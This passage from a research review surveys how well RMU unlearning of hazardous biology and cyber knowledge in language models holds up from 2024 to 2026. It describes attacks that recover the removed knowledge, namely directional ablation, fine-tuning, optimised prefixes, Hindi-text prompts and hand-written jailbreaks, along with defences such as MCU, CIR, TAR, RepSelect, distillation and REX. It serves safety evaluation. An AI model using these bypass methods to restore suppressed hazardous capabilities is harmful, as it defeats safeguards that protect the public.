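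Some of the recovered accuracy may also come from clues in the answer options rather than knowledge of biology. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions. They also found that, of the 172 questions gemma-2b-it answered correctly in every possible order of the options, it could still do so for 39 without seeing the question. Junk in the residual stream would disrupt this kind of guessing too, and ablation would restore it. In principle, a model that regained coherence but no biology knowledge could climb from 30% to 42% just by choosing the longest option. That is about half of the gain from removing one direction in Zephyr-7B, and a third of the gain from removing one direction per layer.

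The multiple-choice scores therefore overstate how much usable knowledge came back. They also overstate how much RMU removed, because the original model could use those shortcuts too. A score of 64.7% is still far above what the longest-option rule can achieve.

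## How claims of robust unlearning changed, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, Li and colleagues had evidence that RMU did more than hide knowledge. Their linear probes found almost none of it in the unlearned models, and their automated prompt attack failed to extract it. Later teams confirmed that RMU resists probes and many prompts, but they did not treat this resistance as evidence that the knowledge is gone.

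### What probes and prompts can show

A linear probe can find an answer only if the model has already computed it, so it misses facts that are stored in the weights but unused. The probes correctly showed that RMU models, with junk in their activations, were not computing the answers. They could not show whether the same weights could compute the answers from a clean input, which only an intervention such as ablation can test. Deeb and Roger (2024) made the same objection to probes in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, using RMU as their example.

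A probe's result can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), a rival method to RMU, by putting irrelevant Hindi text in front of WMDP-Bio questions. The model's accuracy rose to 57.3%, and probes could now decode the answers from its activations, although its weights had not changed.

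The Hindi text had no such effect on RMU. Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on three model families by rewriting the questions as poems or conversations, translating them, or adding five worked examples. None of this changed RMU's score much, and they concluded that RMU removes knowledge robustly.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, had earlier tested similar prompts on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. Their abstract reports that simple prompts can raise accuracy more than tenfold, a figure that comes from another method, LLMU. For RMU on WMDP-Bio, the best prompt, a Hindi translation, only doubled the score from 14.6% to 29.3%. The starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing because they counted a failure to pick an option as a wrong answer. The translation made the model answer more often, but its accuracy on the questions it answered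 fell from 39% to 32%.

Doshi and Stickland then fine-tuned the same model on ordinary web pages. Its score rose to 65.7% in biology and 41.1% in cybersecurity, both within a point of the original model's. In most of their fine-tuning runs, 100 training steps were enough for a full recovery. This indicates that the knowledge was still in the model, and that their prompt results measure how hard it is to reach through text.

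Testing a model against prompts also shows only how it handles the prompts that someone has tried. Deeb and Roger point to another 2024 study, whose first author was also Nathaniel Li, in which people jailbroke RMU with hand-written attacks although it had resisted many automated ones. This matters more for Li and colleagues' original claims than the white-box results do, because their threat model included users who can only send text.

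### Relearning some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger proposed a stricter definition of removal. Suppose a model knows the year in which an organisation was founded. If unlearning has removed that fact, the final weights should look no different, apart from chance variation, from those of a model that had originally learned another year. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the original model's weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they approximated it with a relearning test:

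1. Collect facts that nobody could infer from one another, and split them into two groups, T and V.
2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

The facts in T don't help a model infer those in V, so any accuracy it regains on V after fine-tuning on T should come from knowledge it still had. They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. Their datasets included historical dates and a version of WMDP cut from 3,260 questions to 785 to remove overlapping facts. For RMU and two other methods, the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning was at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on T also restored most of the accuracy lost by the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

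The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it is not comparable with the gap recovered in Arditi and Chughtai's note. For example, if the fine-tuned original model scored 60%, a ratio of 88% would put the unlearned model at about 53%. Guessing would score 25%, so the unlearned model's margin over guessing would be about 79% of the original's.

The test is valid only if training on T does not teach the model about V. Deeb and Roger checked this with randomly generated names and birth years. A model not previously trained on any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after training on T, not far above guessing. They also built a model that hid the birthdays of particular people but still gave other people's, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 32% to 92%.

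Passing the test would not prove that the knowledge had been removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might not help recover the rest. The test also cannot cover skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent facts.

### Can the test itself supply the answers?

In 2025, Feng and colleagues questioned whether the evidence for shallow unlearning was sound. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors in a benchmark called TOFU. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, even though the model predates the benchmark and its original training data could not have included them. The questions apparently share patterns that make the answers easier to guess, so higher accuracy after fine-tuning does not always mean that old knowledge has returned.

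They raised a similar doubt about the optimised prefix that Łucki and colleagues had used to bring RMU's biology score to 53.9%. A prefix of 100 tokens, each chosen from about 32,000, can carry roughly 1,500 bits. Encoding the correct letter for 55% of the WMDP-Bio questions takes about 1,430, so the prefix could in principle have contained those answers. To test this, they trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP-Bio questions until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that copy. The same prefix raised the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

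That result shows that a prefix can raise a score even when there is no unlearning to undo. It is weaker evidence that the prefix contained answers, because the prefix may just have helped a small model handle the multiple-choice format. Łucki and colleagues' search had used only six questions, so it had no obvious source for the answers to more than a thousand others.

This objection applies much less to directional ablation, because nobody chose the direction by rewarding correct answers, and ablation uses it only to delete the same component on every question. This is true even though, by the same crude count of bits, a direction of several thousand numbers could hold far more information than a 100-token prefix.

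Feng and colleagues' other objection, about answer format, does apply to ablation. With the optimised prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four letters, but only 26.3% when it had to write out its answer. The published ablation scores also come from choosing letters, so they share this weakness. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Pal (2025) compared twelve unlearning methods and found that multiple-choice scores often overstate how well unlearning worked because they don't measure what a model writes.

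### Why fine-tuning works so quickly

In May 2026, Xiao, Xu and colleagues offered a general explanation of why fine-tuning can reverse unlearning, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous text and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations varied most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those directions, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Unlearning changed the activations less along the many minor directions, but more of that change survived fine-tuning.

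They derived an approximate formula for the share of the change along direction k that fine-tuning reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along direction k, T is the number of fine-tuning steps, and c is a positive constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree. Many texts share the dominant directions, so training on almost any related material restores them.

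If this is right, unlearning should last longer when it works along the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues tested this with two techniques. Their Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. An earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes them from the weight updates. They applied both to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains the MLP blocks to stop producing outputs similar to their original ones, and then ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test on WMDP-Cyber.

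| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 57.6% (no unlearning) | | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Either technique alone did little to make RMU last, but together they cut the rebound from 26 points to under 12. MLP Breaking with both techniques was the best variant, rebounding by fewer than 6 points. Plain RMU also lost 12 points on MMLU, compared with one point in Li and colleagues' original experiment on Zephyr-7B, so it was a weaker baseline here than in 2024.

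These scores measure resistance to fine-tuning, not to ablation, and the theory does not explain why ablation works. RMU's target vector is random, so in a space with thousands of dimensions it is unlikely to line up with the few dominant directions. Ablation removes the junk easily because the junk points in nearly the same direction on every hazardous question, regardless of how much the original activations varied along that direction.

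### Methods meant to last

TAR, a tamper-resistant training method from Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks are less likely to succeed. Jang and colleagues found that TAR withstood their prompts but lowered the model's general ability, which may account for part of its apparent robustness. Resistance to one attack also need not carry over to another. In the Llama-3-8B repeat, a version of RMU trained to withstand fine-tuning was no harder to undo by ablation. Deeb and Roger also broke RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's harmful representations to make fine-tuning harder, after trying many learning rates and training lengths.

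*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) applies the same idea as MCU and CIR to the weight updates. The method calculates the update that would unlearn the hazardous text, weakens the part along the 512 most prominent directions, and applies the rest in a single step. The researchers tested it on three models and five datasets, then fine-tuned each model on related harmful material. Afterward, the probability of the unwanted answer was still below its original level, and the reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five older methods. MMLU scores stayed within 1 to 2% of the original.

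Part of that advantage comes from how the methods were compared. Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once it changed the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. Under that limit, RMU barely unlearned WMDP-Bio in Llama-3.1-8B, so the attack had little to undo. RepSelect's result on that task is still impressive, with the probability of a correct answer at 0.017 after unlearning and only 0.033 after the fine-tuning attack. Attacks designed with knowledge of the method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, though the group tested them on only two models and two datasets.

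In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with random initial weights to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. The new model does not inherit the old weights, so it has little chance to pick up knowledge that the unlearned model retains but never expresses. The group showed that the random starting point matters by training two models to copy a third that had not been trained on any Korean text. One started from random weights and the other from a model already trained on Korean. Both learned to copy the third model's outputs almost exactly, but when the group then trained them on Korean, the one with earlier Korean training learned it much faster.

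Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with noise and then repairing it by distillation. More noise made the unlearning more lasting but required more computing. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the computing. Those experiments used small models that learned Korean or arithmetic. On WMDP, with the larger Gemma-2-2B, the method made relearning harder but reduced MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. The group suspected that they had not distilled for long enough, because they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

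Lee and colleagues judge other methods against filtering the training data, because a model that never saw the hazardous material has no hidden knowledge of it. Such a model will still learn the material if someone trains it on enough of it, so robustness here means only that an attacker has no leftover knowledge to build on. Filtering requires checking the entire training collection and training the model again, whereas the distillation method needed labels for just 0.01% of the data. Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical at the scale of current training collections.

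In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues proposed in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* to move hazardous knowledge into parts of the model that a developer can delete. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. REX adds eight new experts to each mixture-of-experts layer, copied from the existing experts whose use rises most on hazardous text relative to general text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text updates only the old ones, and the router learns to keep the two kinds of text apart. The developer can then delete the new experts before releasing the model publicly and keep the full version for authorised users.

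Deletion alone lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's WMDP-Bio score only from 83.2% to 62.9%, because much of the knowledge was still in the rest of the network. Jin and colleagues then applied a light round of RMU, which lowered the score to 32.4%. The finished model scored 77.2% on MMLU, about five points below the original, with most of the loss in biology and health. They next fine-tuned several versions on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed.

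| Version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning | WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, new experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, new experts deleted after fine-tuning | 32.4% (with the experts deleted) | 42.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last figure, 42.8%. They got it by fine-tuning the model with the new experts in place and then deleting those experts, which also removed much of what the model had relearned. Someone who downloads the public version does not have those experts, so 63.0% is the better guide to the effect of their fine-tuning. That is still about 15 points below RMU alone, but the fine-tuning recovers a large part of what REX had removed.

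### RMU in late 2026, with open weights and behind an API

RMU is now both a common baseline and a component of newer methods. Jin and colleagues compare REX with RMU and also use RMU for their final clean-up. *Forget What Comes Next*, from November 2026, uses RMU as one of six baselines and borrows the form of its retain loss for a new method, PINT. The paper also gives a new example of RMU's imprecision. The researchers taught a small model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them. RMU succeeded, but accuracy on those people's university subjects fell from 99% to 19%, whereas with PINT it was 97%. These are all research uses, and in 2024 Doshi and Stickland knew of no system in actual use that relied on RMU or LLMU.

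RMU offers little lasting protection for a model whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can undo the unlearning by ablating the junk or fine-tuning the model. A user could also undo it by accident while adapting the model for something harmless, since the instruction data that brought RMU's score in Qwen3.5 back to 78.3% contained no life-science material.

RMU is more useful behind an API that only exchanges text. Customers cannot remove a direction from activations they cannot access, and most of the rewordings researchers tried had little effect. The hand-written jailbreaks show that RMU can still be bypassed this way, so a company would need other safeguards as well.

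An API that offers fine-tuning is closer to the open-weight case if the company applies unlearning first, because customers can then reverse it without ever seeing the weights. Li and colleagues had proposed unlearning after fine-tuning, as the last step before the company serves the customer's model. The REX results suggest that this order matters a great deal. Deleting the experts after fine-tuning instead of before it lowered the final WMDP-Bio score by 20 points in Qwen3.5, and by about 10 and 14 points in two other models. A company that runs the model itself can always make removal the last step, but a developer that publishes the weights can't control later fine-tuning.
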